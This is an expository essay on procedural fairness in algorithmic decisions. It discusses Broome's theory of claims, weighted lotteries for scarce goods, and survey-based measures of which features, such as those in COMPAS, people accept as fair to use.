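A less demanding view than Rawls's is that a process is fair if it treats like cases alike, whether or not the rest of society is just. Software seems well suited to this, because a program gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) call this requirement the Like Cases Maxim. They accept it as a necessary condition of procedural justice, but argue that automated systems fail to meet it in an unjust society.

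### When are two cases alike?

Their example is an American mortgage lender whose system predicts defaults accurately and gives the same answer to everyone with the same risk. It rejects four high-risk applicants. A is a single mother who has gaps in her employment record because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a historically redlined district, where lenders used to refuse loans because of the residents' race and schools are still underfunded. D is just as likely to default but hasn't faced comparable disadvantages.

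Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the premises that a just procedure treats like cases alike and different cases differently, and that in an unjust society, whether cases are alike depends partly on how injustice has affected people's circumstances. A system built for accuracy doesn't account for this, because it can predict who will default without identifying the cause. It therefore treats A, B and C like D, although their cases differ in a morally important way. Applying the same code to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it only ensures that people with the same predicted risk are treated alike, and somebody chose risk as the only similarity that counts.

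Deleting race from the data doesn't solve it either. Redlined districts have more pavement and fewer trees, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature reflects past discrimination. Without data on race, the lender also has more trouble measuring how much race affects the results.

Even in mathematical versions of the maxim, someone has to decide what counts as similar. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed measuring how different two people are, for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants are a distance *d* apart, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most *d*. If they are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other must have at least a 60% chance. Taken literally, this rules out most sharp cutoffs, since two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cutoff have chances of 0 and 1. But the formula doesn't determine how far apart A and D are.

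The second premise is the controversial one. A critic could say that a mortgage decision is about repayment, and that A and D are alike in that respect. On this view, society may owe A something for her disadvantages, but this lender doesn't. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think private lenders share the duty because they shape social structures and have a history of racial discrimination. This argument is more convincing for B and C than for A, whose problem was childcare. They concede that someone could accept all their practical conclusions but justify them by a principle other than procedural justice.

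Those conclusions are mainly about the people who act on a system's outputs. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call a loan officer "doxastically negligent" if she decides how to treat an applicant from the output alone, without considering whether it settles the matter. She can be negligent even if her decision is right. Before refusing a loan, she should consider whether different terms would work, whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than others, and whether she is biased herself. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has disadvantaged the applicant, she should offer a more lenient rate. If she isn't sure, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt for now and look for more information, taking care not to invade the applicant's privacy.

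Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that suspending belief need not paralyze decision-makers, since a lender can approve more loans to disadvantaged groups and treat its refusals as open to revision. A bigger worry is that two careful officers could reach different conclusions about the same file, which is the inconsistency the maxim was supposed to prevent. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that caution and the maxim sometimes conflict, and think caution should usually take priority. The maxim needs a standard of similarity from elsewhere, and the most developed candidate is a theory of what each person is owed.

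### Claims and their strength

Some reasons to give a person a good are duties owed to that person, and the philosopher John Broome calls these reasons "claims". A patient who needs a kidney has a claim to one. If she is a surgeon who would go on to save others, that is another reason to save her, but it isn't a duty owed to her, so it doesn't strengthen her claim. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude. In a 1990 paper, Broome proposed that fairness requires "that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Equal claims should be satisfied equally and stronger claims more fully, but weaker claims should still be satisfied to some degree.

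In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller emphasises that this principle is entirely comparative. If two people have equal claims and neither gets anything, Broome considers the treatment perfectly fair. He thinks people should also get what they have a claim to, but counts this as a separate requirement. Piller imagines a teacher who marks every essay by rolling dice. The students are right to complain, but the teacher has treated them equally. By the same reasoning, an agency that ran the same worthless software on every benefit claim could be fair in Broome's sense.

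A kidney can't be divided between patients in proportion to their claims. If two patients have equal claims, the perfectly fair option is to give the kidney to neither, but that would waste it. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances, so it treats them equally in one respect even though only one gets the kidney. Broome considers this less fair than withholding the kidney but fairer than simply picking someone. A utilitarian has trouble explaining why the coin toss is better than picking someone, since the total benefit is the same either way. Broome had already argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that a utilitarian approach to random selection was inadequate.

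### Equal rates and equal chances

In 2022, the philosopher Sune Holm used Broome's principle to interpret the conflicting group fairness metrics. Holm argued that each metric requires equal chances for people with equal claims, but that the metrics differ in whose claims they treat as equal. The statistical conflict would then become an ethical question that might have an answer. Suppose a court uses a tool to decide which defendants to release. If all defendants who wouldn't reoffend have an equal claim to release, the tool should wrongly flag the same share of them in each group. If equal claims instead belong to defendants for whom the tool makes the same prediction, those predictions should be right equally often in each group. Holm preferred the first view, which bases claims on what is true of the defendants, not on what a tool predicts.

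Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), object that equal rates across groups do not give individuals equal chances. A false positive rate describes a group, not each person in it. Most decision software is deterministic, meaning that a person's features fully determine the output. Each person's chance of being wrongly flagged is therefore 0 or 1, even if the group's rate is 20%.

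The problem remains even if the system uses chance. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men would not reoffend, and of these people the system releases 20% of the Black women and white men and 60% of the Black men and white women. The release rate is then 40% for women, men, Black defendants and white defendants, but a Black woman is only a third as likely to be released as a Black man.

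This objection seems decisive against Holm's version, but Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), tries to repair that version by considering what causes each decision. Suppose a hospital draws lots for a kidney and the winner has friends on the staff. The draw was fair if the losers would still have lost had they been the ones with friends there, even if the laws of physics had fixed the result in advance. Similarly, we can ask whether an applicant would have got the same decision if their race or sex had been different.

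Castro adapts an example from Kusner and colleagues, in which a law school admits applicants if a model predicts a first-year grade average above 3.7. One applicant is a white man who scores 7.5 out of 10 for both ability and conscientiousness. His college grade average is 3.5 and his admission test score is 150, so the model predicts 3.8 and the school admits him. In the example, a causal model shows that a Black woman with the same ability and conscientiousness would have a grade average of 3.0 and a test score of 145, because of obstacles such as stereotyping. The school's model predicts 3.5 for her, so the school rejects her. If only ability and conscientiousness give an applicant a claim to a place, the school has treated equal claims unequally.

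Castro also points out that Holm's metrics concern only people with equal claims, and suggests that a person with a strong claim should lose only if they could easily have won. For example, two admission rules could be equally accurate overall, with one using an applicant's best two scores from three tests and the other using the parents' education. A good student rejected under the testing rule may have had two bad days, but one rejected because of her parents' education would have been rejected however well she performed. Castro's approach favours the tests, although error rates alone would show no difference. Because nobody can directly observe what would have happened, Castro still uses group error rates, but as evidence of unfairness and not as its definition.

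### Drawing lots for one place

Deterministic software can satisfy Castro's version. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that software should often hold an actual lottery when a good is scarce. Under Broome's rule, as Sharadin (2016) describes it in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, each person's relative chance equals the relative strength of their claim. Suppose a training programme has one place and three applicants, with claims of strength 3, 2 and 1. The strengths add up to 6, so the chances are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

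| Strength of claim | Highest score wins | Weighted lottery | Equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Jain and colleagues draw two conditions from Broome: a stronger claim should bring a greater chance, and every claim should bring some chance. The weighted lottery meets both conditions, while the equal lottery fails the first. Giving the place to the highest scorer fails both, because the other two applicants have no chance and the difference between their claims has no effect.

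If there is more than one place, Jain and colleagues draw one winner, remove that person and recalculate the chances for the next draw. With two places, the three applicants' overall chances of getting one are 85%, 73% and 42%. These are no longer in the ratio 3:2:1, but they still meet both conditions.

One argument for drawing lots is that the scores are uncertain. In a standard set of American census records, 95% of people had a combination of features found among both high and low earners, so no model using those features could reliably tell the two apart. Equally accurate models also often disagree about the same person, who may be rejected only because the developer happened to keep one model over another.

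Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. If the scores are the best available estimates, the top scorer still has the strongest expected claim, and a lottery makes her less likely to get the place. Less is lost by holding a lottery when the scores are uncertain, but the reason for holding one has to come from another argument, such as Broome's view that weaker claims also deserve a chance.

The argument from repeated decisions is better. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. Suppose three employers each have one interview slot and rank the three applicants by the same scores. The top applicant gets all three interviews and the other two get none. If each employer instead holds its own weighted lottery, the chances of getting no interview at all are

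(1/2)³ = 27/216, (2/3)³ = 64/216 and (5/6)³ = 125/216.

These add up to 1, so on average the employers shut out one person instead of two. Jain and colleagues ran simulations with more than two decision-makers. A partial lottery that reduced the expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%. Lotteries can also help when early success leads to later success, as when people who get training find it easier to get more.

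Human decision-makers are already inconsistent, but Jain and colleagues don't consider this an adequate substitute for a lottery, because human biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. They oppose lotteries in criminal justice because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals and the court should judge each case separately.

### What a lottery costs

Lotteries waste some of the benefit. Suppose the strengths of 3, 2 and 1 are the months of unemployment that the training place would prevent. Giving it to the strongest claimant prevents three months, while the weighted lottery prevents an average of

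(1/2 × 3) + (1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 1) = 2⅓ months.

That is a loss of 22%. Jain and colleagues found much smaller losses when they drew lots for only some of the places. They used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. The task was to pick a quarter of the people for help, and a pick counted as successful if the person stayed unemployed that long. Choosing the highest scorers succeeded 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model. When they instead gave half the places to the top scorers and held a weighted lottery for the rest among people near the cutoff, the success rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

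Another version used 11 models, each trained on half of the training data. Everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place. A lottery filled the other places from the people whom at least one model had ranked there, giving better chances to those picked by more models. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and the success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%, or one fewer successful pick in every 500. Choosing the top scorers did at least slightly better in every comparison that Jain and colleagues tabulated, so the drop seems to be real, though small. They suggest that it may sometimes be illusory because the scores are so uncertain.

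People may also resent losing by chance to someone with a weaker claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Even if a lottery gives her 999 chances in 1,000, it seems wrong to take the risk. Piller prefers an example in which both people would benefit equally. Two colleagues finish a job early and one can go home. If one did nine hours of the work and the other did one, it would be unfair if a lottery sent home the one who did less. But if their contributions were nearly equal, it would also seem unfair to give the one who did slightly less no chance at all.

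Piller thinks Broome's theory can accommodate both judgements. Denying someone a chance is unfair to them, though less so if their claim is weak. But letting someone with a weaker claim win is also unfair, and the unfairness grows with the gap between the claims. A lottery is therefore fairer only when the claims are similar, and Broome himself recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". On this reading, the 3-2-1 lottery is questionable, because the strongest claimant loses half the time, and in a third of those cases she loses to someone whose claim is only a third as strong as hers. It would probably be better to exclude the weakest claimant and draw lots between the other two, if even their claims are close enough. Jain and colleagues' partial lotteries follow similar reasoning, using scores to decide the clear cases and chance to decide the close ones.

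Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. Piller replies that calculating them is sometimes easy, as with hours worked, and that in other cases a rough range may be enough. The objection also applies to ranking people by score, which needs numbers too. A small mistake matters more with a sharp cutoff, where it can take someone's chance from 1 to 0, than in a lottery, where it changes their chance slightly.

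A lottery may still be unpopular. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, reports considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, allocated school places by lottery. Saunders nonetheless defends lotteries for people with equal claims, because a lottery gives each of them an equal chance and excludes unjust influences. An auction, by contrast, would favour families with more money.

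### A proof about error-prone procedures

*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* concludes from a mathematical proof that, among procedures that make mistakes, only lotteries and "degenerate" procedures, which treat everyone identically, can guarantee equally deserving people equal chances whatever their other traits.

The proof uses a criminal trial as its example and makes several assumptions. Each defendant is either guilty or innocent, even if nobody can discover which, and this alone determines what the defendant deserves. The court is deterministic, so a set of facts, *X*, settles each verdict. *X* includes the evidence and influences such as the defendant's tone of voice or whether the judge is hungry. Any trait other than guilt or innocence is morally arbitrary. Finally, equally deserving people must have the same chance of conviction in every possible group, including groups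 of one person. The underlying idea, that people equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal chances, comes from *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023).

Suppose the court convicts some innocent people but not all of them. Write *X* = 0 if the facts lead to conviction and *X* = 1 if they lead to acquittal, and divide the innocent defendants accordingly. Then

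P(convicted | innocent, *X* = 0) = 1 and P(convicted | innocent, *X* = 1) = 0.

Everyone in both groups deserves acquittal, and *X* is an arbitrary trait because it is not itself guilt or innocence. The court has therefore given equally deserving people different chances of acquittal. The same reasoning applies if the court acquits only some guilty people.

A deterministic court can avoid this only by giving all innocent people the same verdict and all guilty people the same verdict. It could do so by never making a mistake, by convicting everyone, or by acquitting everyone. It could also convict all the innocent people and acquit all the guilty ones, but the proof excludes such perverse courts. A coin toss also avoids the problem, because no fact before the toss separates the people it will convict from those it will acquit.

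The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a group can consist of one person. Every innocent person whom the court convicts is then a group with a 100% conviction rate, so the proof shows little more than that a fixed rule that makes mistakes must make them about particular people. It does not justify deciding trials by tossing a coin, which would convict half of the innocent defendants.

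It also doesn't support the weighted lotteries that Jain and colleagues recommend. Suppose the three applicants for the training place have equal claims, but the software mistakenly scores them 3, 2 and 1. The lottery gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, although they deserve equal chances. To pass the test, a lottery would have to ignore the scores or use the true strengths of the claims, which nobody knows.

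The most questionable assumption is that everything except desert is arbitrary. Fingerprints on a weapon don't make someone guilty, so the proof treats them as just as arbitrary as hair colour. The obvious objection is that fingerprints are good evidence of guilt, but the paper responds that correlation with guilt is not enough to distinguish legitimate evidence from prejudice. A defendant's sex might also be correlated with guilt, yet most people would think it unfair to convict someone for being a man.

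A court could still give equally deserving men and women equal chances without drawing lots, because the proof shows only that it can't do this for all possible groups at once. But someone has to decide which groups matter, and the paper concludes that this decision requires a separate theory of which traits are morally arbitrary, since a theory of what people deserve doesn't provide one.

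## Fairness as a matter of which information is used

Anyone who knew which information about a person was fair to use would also know which traits are morally arbitrary. This suggests a simpler account, in which a process is fair if the decision-maker uses only acceptable information. Courts already follow this account in part by rejecting irrelevant evidence and evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search, even if the latter is accurate. Anti-discrimination law restricts the use of a few traits, such as race and sex. Computer scientists have extended the idea to every feature in a model, and have mostly used surveys to find out which features people accept.

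### Reasons for objecting to a feature

COMPAS, the tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, relies on a long questionnaire. It covers whether the defendant's parents were ever arrested, what grades the defendant got at school, and whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, drew on law and philosophy to list eight properties that might affect whether such information is fair to use:

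- Choice: whether the feature results from the person's own decisions. Nobody chooses to have a parent with a criminal record.
- Reliability: whether anyone can assess it dependably. It is hard to learn someone's real attitude to crime from a question about hungry people.
- Privacy: whether the information is private, as teenage drug use might be.
- Relevance: whether it bears on the decision. School grades may have little to do with bail.
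- Causing the outcome: whether it makes the person more or less likely to do what the model predicts.
- Vicious cycles: whether using it could trap people in bad circumstances. If courts jail people for longer because their friends have criminal records, more people will have friends with criminal records.
- Causing disparity: whether using it would harm protected groups, as using the safety of a defendant's neighbourhood might.
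- Group membership as a cause: whether people have the feature because they belong to a protected group.

The first of these comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their choices but shouldn't lose out because of bad luck.

These grounds can conflict. Age, for example, is easy to verify and helps to predict crime, but nobody chooses it. Some of the grounds also have little to do with process. An objection about privacy or choice concerns the information itself, so it could stand even if using the information did no further harm. But vicious cycles and disparities are effects of using the information, so someone who rejects a feature because it would widen the gap between groups is judging the results of using that feature.

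### Counting the people who accept a model

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned the view into a number. They define the process fairness of a model as the share of people who think it is fair to use every one of the model's features. Write *U* for the set of people who judge the features and *U*<sub>*f*</sub> for those who accept feature *f*. For a model with a set of features *F*,

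process fairness(*F*) = |⋂<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> *U*<sub>*f*</sub>| / |*U*|.

The symbol ⋂ means the set of people who belong to all the sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of people in it. Suppose ten people judge two features. Nine accept prior offences, five accept age and four accept both. A model scores 0.9 if it uses only prior offences, 0.5 if it uses only age, and 0.4 if it uses both.

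Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think people are good at judging whether a feature is private or relevant but bad at guessing how it will affect decisions. They therefore define three versions of the score:

- Feature-apriori fairness uses the opinions people have before they learn about any effects.
- Feature-accuracy fairness replaces *U*<sub>*f*</sub>, for any feature that makes the model more accurate, with the people who would accept the feature on that condition.
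- Feature-disparity fairness replaces *U*<sub>*f*</sub>, for any feature that makes the results more unequal, with the people who would accept the feature even so.

In the example, suppose that age makes the predictions more accurate but the error rates more unequal. Three more people might accept both features if they learned that age improves accuracy, raising the score to 0.7. Two of the original four might change their minds if they learned that it increases disparity, lowering the score to 0.2. A designer would want to know what people think when they know both facts. The surveys can't show this, because the researchers asked about the two conditions in separate questions.

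### What the all-or-nothing rule implies

Adding a feature can never raise the score, because anyone who already objects to the model will still object to it. A model with no features has a perfect score of 1, but it makes the same decision about everyone.

The score depends heavily on whether the same people keep objecting. Suppose 90% of people accept each of ten features. If the same tenth of people object to all ten, the model scores 0.9. If the objections are independent, it scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and with 20 such features it would score about 0.12. If a different tenth of people object to each of the ten features, the score is zero, although 90% of people accept any given feature.

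How designers divide the information into features also matters. The COMPAS records have separate features for juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences. Someone who objects only to counting misdemeanours would reject a model that uses all three, but might accept one that uses a single "juvenile record" feature. A developer could therefore merge the features to get a better fairness score while the court went on using much the same information.

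Another consequence is that an objectionable feature lowers the score less when the model already uses others. Suppose three of the ten people accept sex as a feature, and two of those three also accept prior offences and age. Sex alone would lower the score from 1 to 0.3. Adding it to a model that already uses prior offences and age would lower the score only from 0.4 to 0.2, because most of the people who object to sex had already rejected the model. Mathematicians call this pattern submodularity. It makes good models easier to find, but it gives designers little reason to leave an offensive feature out of a model that most people already reject.

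### The COMPAS and stop-and-frisk data

An earlier paper by the same team, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), gives the exact survey results for nine features in the COMPAS records that ProPublica collected in Broward County. The researchers asked 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether it was fair to use each feature. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

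| Feature | If it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk | Before learning of any effects | If it makes predictions more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of current charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of current charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
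| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

Twice as many people supported using race if it made predictions more accurate, but most still opposed it. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, no model that uses race can have a feature-apriori score above 0.21.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine features, including the empty one. The most accurate model was right about 68.1% of defendants but scored only 0.12 for feature-apriori fairness. Among the models that used any features, the fairest used only prior offences. It scored 0.95 and was right about 63.0% of defendants, compared with 55.6% for the model with no features. Choosing the prior-offences model over the most accurate one would mean about 50 more mistakes for every 1,000 defendants.

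The 2018 paper repeated the exercise with 200 workers judging each feature, and added 2011 records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped people they suspected of a crime. The task with these records was to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon, using up to 30 features. The workers thought it fairer to use signs directly related to a crime, such as suspicion of a violent offence, than vaguer ones such as "acting furtively". They rated sex and race as less fair to use than either.

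With 30 features there are more than a billion possible models, too many to train. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore used a faster search for the set of features that gives the most accuracy within a limit on unfairness. As the set grows, each new feature usually adds less accuracy and less unfairness, and standard algorithms use this pattern to find a good set without trying every combination. Accuracy follows the pattern only roughly, so the usual mathematical guarantees don't strictly apply. But when the researchers tried every combination of the nine COMPAS features, and of 16 of the stop-and-frisk features, they found that the fast search had come close to the best possible result.

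They then gradually relaxed the limit on unfairness, which is 1 minus the fairness score. In the COMPAS data, accuracy rose sharply once the search could include prior offences, then slowly as it added the current charge and juvenile felonies. When the limit reached 0.55, the search dropped the charge and the juvenile record and paired prior offences with age. Accuracy jumped again, then barely improved. Most of the remaining conflict between accuracy and acceptability in these data is therefore about age. A court that refuses to consider age respects the view that people shouldn't suffer for something they can't control, but it will make more mistakes, some of which could put harmless people in jail.

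Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also measured outcome fairness, by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people to the gap in false negative rates. (A false negative is a positive case that the system marks as negative.) In both data sets, the models with high process fairness had small gaps, while the gaps varied widely among models with low process fairness. The researchers think this is because the features most people accepted happened to carry little information about race, and they don't expect this to be true everywhere.

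Part of the result also follows from the definition. A model with no features has perfect process fairness and no gap in error rates, because it treats everyone identically. The models that score almost as well tend to use very few features. Still, a court with similar data might get fairer outcomes by using information that people find acceptable. Equalizing outcomes wouldn't necessarily make the process fairer, because methods that do this don't stop a model from using features that people reject.

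### Choosing features without a survey

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, replace people's opinions with statistics. When their program considers adding a feature to a model, it looks for the highest value of

accuracy − weight × unfairness,

where unfairness is one of six group fairness metrics and the designers choose the weight. Suppose a feature would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74 but also raise unfairness from 0.05 to 0.10. With a weight of 0, adding it improves the total by 0.04. With a weight of 1, adding it lowers the total by 0.01, so the program leaves it out.

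Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on four data sets, one of them simulated. For most combinations of metric and model type, a higher weight reduced unfairness, and the program picked sensitive features less often. Accuracy usually fell too. In a few cases, the models showed little unfairness to begin with, and changing the weight affected neither accuracy nor unfairness.

The method takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it counts a feature as unfair only if the feature makes the results more unequal. Under this method, it would be fair for an employer to read applicants' private messages as long as doing so didn't widen the gap between groups. In a survey, people can at least object that the messages are none of the employer's business.

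### Why people disagree

Political views affect which features people accept. In the 2018 survey on COMPAS, very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did. Liberals also lowered their ratings much more if a feature would increase disparity.

To find out why people disagree, the study of the eight properties surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 other Americans, chosen to resemble the population. Participants rated ten topics from the COMPAS questionnaire for fairness and for the eight properties, on scales from 1 to 7. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. They were almost evenly split on personality (46% fair, 44% unfair). A majority rated each of five topics unfair, including education (71%) and the criminal history of family and friends (67%). None of the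 five is a protected attribute, so removing only race and sex would leave all of them in use.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a simple model that predicted, with about 88% accuracy, whether a person would call a feature fair from that person's ratings of its eight properties. One set of weights worked for most participants, which suggests that people reason in similar ways once they have decided which properties a feature has. Participants disagreed much more about the properties, especially causal ones, such as whether a feature leads people to break their bail conditions. If this is right, much of the moral disagreement is about facts, and better data might reduce it. But people may also disagree about the causal graph that methods such as the one by Tang and colleagues start from, which could make those methods harder to apply.

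In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) surveyed 2,157 people about decisions on bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties again predicted people's fairness judgements, with 82% accuracy overall, and a model trained on one type of decision also worked on the others. But relevance alone usually predicted the judgements about as well as all eight properties, and Albach found the same in the original data. Calling a feature relevant may just be another way of calling it fair, in which case the prediction explains very little.

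Albach therefore ran another survey, which asked whether a feature would make decisions more accurate instead of whether it was relevant. The predictions mostly got worse, so some people had probably used "relevant" to mean "fair". Even so, the belief that a feature improves accuracy was still the best single predictor for most types of decision. The exceptions were hospital care when Albach excluded white participants, and insurance when Albach excluded men.

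People probably often object to a feature because they think it doesn't work. Some may instead decide that a feature is unfair and then deny that it is relevant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people rated a feature's properties similarly whether or not the survey also asked about fairness. This shows that the fairness question itself had little influence, but participants could have formed an opinion before the survey began. People also care about more than accuracy, since 58% of the workers in the 2016 survey still rejected the use of race when told to suppose that it improved accuracy.

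*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020, revised 2022) used a survey of 329 Americans to study who disagrees about the fairness of using eight of the COMPAS features. Each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative added 0.24 points to the average fairness rating, or about one point from end to end. But people across the political spectrum ranked the features in nearly the same order, so they disagreed more about how much a court should use any of them than about which were worse.

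Personal experience also seemed to matter. People who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Only about 15% of the sample had attended one, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that the survey shows only correlations. Smaller differences by sex and race are less convincing, because the researchers tested ten characteristics against eight features, and a few results like these would probably appear by chance.

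More recent work shows that people may also accept or reject the same information depending on whom it helps. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. The software described to participants treated everyone alike regardless of group, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured historically marginalised ones. Participants of all political views liked the first kind and condemned the second. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated software that favoured marginalised groups as highly as software that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it as badly as software that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, the split was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group.

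Lima and colleagues attribute much of this to disagreement about who, if anyone, is marginalised. But telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust didn't change their opinions of the software, so supplying facts may do less to settle these arguments than the 2018 study suggested.

Other surveys have found that people change their opinions more readily. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study in which people generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Support increased substantially once they learned that including these features could improve outcomes for minorities. A yes-or-no list of acceptable features can't represent the views of people who object to some uses of race but not others.

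### Whose judgement should count?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' method would work with any group, and they don't claim that online workers are the right people to ask. The case for asking the general public is strongest when a court or public agency makes the decision, since it acts in the public's name. But the score counts everyone equally, so a small group can be outvoted every time. If a minority makes up 10% of the sample and every member objects to a feature, a model that uses it could still score 0.9. Albach warns that samples with a large white majority may misrepresent the people these systems are most likely to harm. One remedy would be to calculate the score separately for each group and report the lowest.

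People with direct experience may know things that others don't. For example, someone who has sat through a bail hearing may have seen how a judge uses a teenage offence. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that such people should help to govern automated decision systems. But people's own interests can affect what they consider fair. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told online workers about an algorithm that awarded a valuable qualification, and the workers thought it less fair if it decided against them. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) warns that anyone who uses such feedback to measure fairness must allow for this bias. Bail decisions also affect people other than defendants, such as future victims.

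Experts are better placed to answer the factual questions. A statistician can test whether school grades help to predict reoffending, and if they don't, there is little reason to collect them. But statistical training doesn't help anyone decide whether a teenager's drug use should stay private. The law is binding and public, and it protects unpopular minorities even when most people would not. But it covers too little to settle the matter alone, since most people rejected the use of the five topics it doesn't protect.

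Discussion might bring these groups closer to agreement. Albach describes a study by van Berkel and colleagues in which people voted on features, discussed them in groups of three and voted again. Participants considered each other's views and sometimes changed their minds, but they did not reach consensus on several borderline features. A sensible division of labour would have experts establish what a feature does, the public and those affected decide whether that is acceptable, and the law set limits that neither can override. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the public and those affected disagree.

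### Proxies and combinations

An acceptable feature can carry information about an unacceptable one. Lenders that refused everyone in certain neighbourhoods could discriminate by race without recording it. Prior offences were the most acceptable feature in the COMPAS survey, but a criminal record depends partly on where the police look for crime. Feature-disparity fairness partly addresses this problem, because people can withdraw their support for a feature if it makes the results more unequal. But 83% of people in the survey still accepted the use of prior offences even if it made Black people more likely to get a high-risk rating. They may have understood the problem and decided that a person's record should count anyway.

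Combinations of facts are harder to deal with. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender knows only whether they rent their home and whether they own a car.

| | Owns a car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 100 from group A | 100 from group B |
| Doesn't rent | 100 from group B | 100 from group A |

In each group, half the applicants rent and half own a car, so neither feature alone predicts an applicant's group, but the two together identify it perfectly. If everyone accepts the use of both features, the model scores 1, even though it could treat the two groups as differently as it could if it were given each applicant's group directly.

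The feature-disparity score in the 2018 paper would miss a disparity that appears only when two features are used together, because the researchers compared a model using each feature alone with a model using no features. In 2016 they had compared the full model with the same model minus one feature, which would catch the problem, since removing either feature removes the disparity. Real data are rarely this neat, but a model with hundreds of features has a huge number of combinations, and researchers could not survey people about them all.

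Adding a feature that people reject can also make a process fairer. In an example from Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, a single mother has gaps in her employment record because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Many people would call her childcare arrangements private, but a lender that sees only the gaps will treat her like someone who kept getting fired. Adding the explanation can lower the all-or-nothing score but cannot raise it.

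A rule against using group membership could harm the people it was meant to protect, depending on what other information the system uses. *Algorithm Design* (2021) examines how a system's inputs determine whether its designers must trade accuracy against equal error rates. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of a hospital that uses medical records to decide who needs care. If the records don't systematically favour one income group, leaving out a patient's income group always makes the results worse, however the hospital weighs accuracy against equality. If the records do favour one group, the effect of leaving it out depends on that weighting.

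### From acceptance to fairness

Suppose 90% of people in a segregated town think lenders should consider race. A lender that used only race would score 0.9, but its process would still be unfair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't claim that people's judgments about features are objectively true, and they expect those judgments to vary with a society's norms.

Popular acceptance still has some value. A court needs people to cooperate with its decisions, and they are more likely to if they can accept how it reached them. Widespread discomfort with a question may also alert designers to a problem they had missed. But the scores don't show how much acceptance is enough, or which opinion counts when people change their minds after learning more. In the 2016 survey, the majority opinion on whether using age was fair depended on whether people were told to suppose that it improved accuracy.

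People's reasons for their survey answers are a better guide to fairness than the share who approve. If a questionnaire can't reliably measure a defendant's attitude to crime, using it is unfair even if 95% of people approve. If a feature is reliable, relevant and under the person's control, low approval may only mean that people don't know this. Surveys are a poor substitute for investigating a feature, and are most useful for finding which features to investigate.

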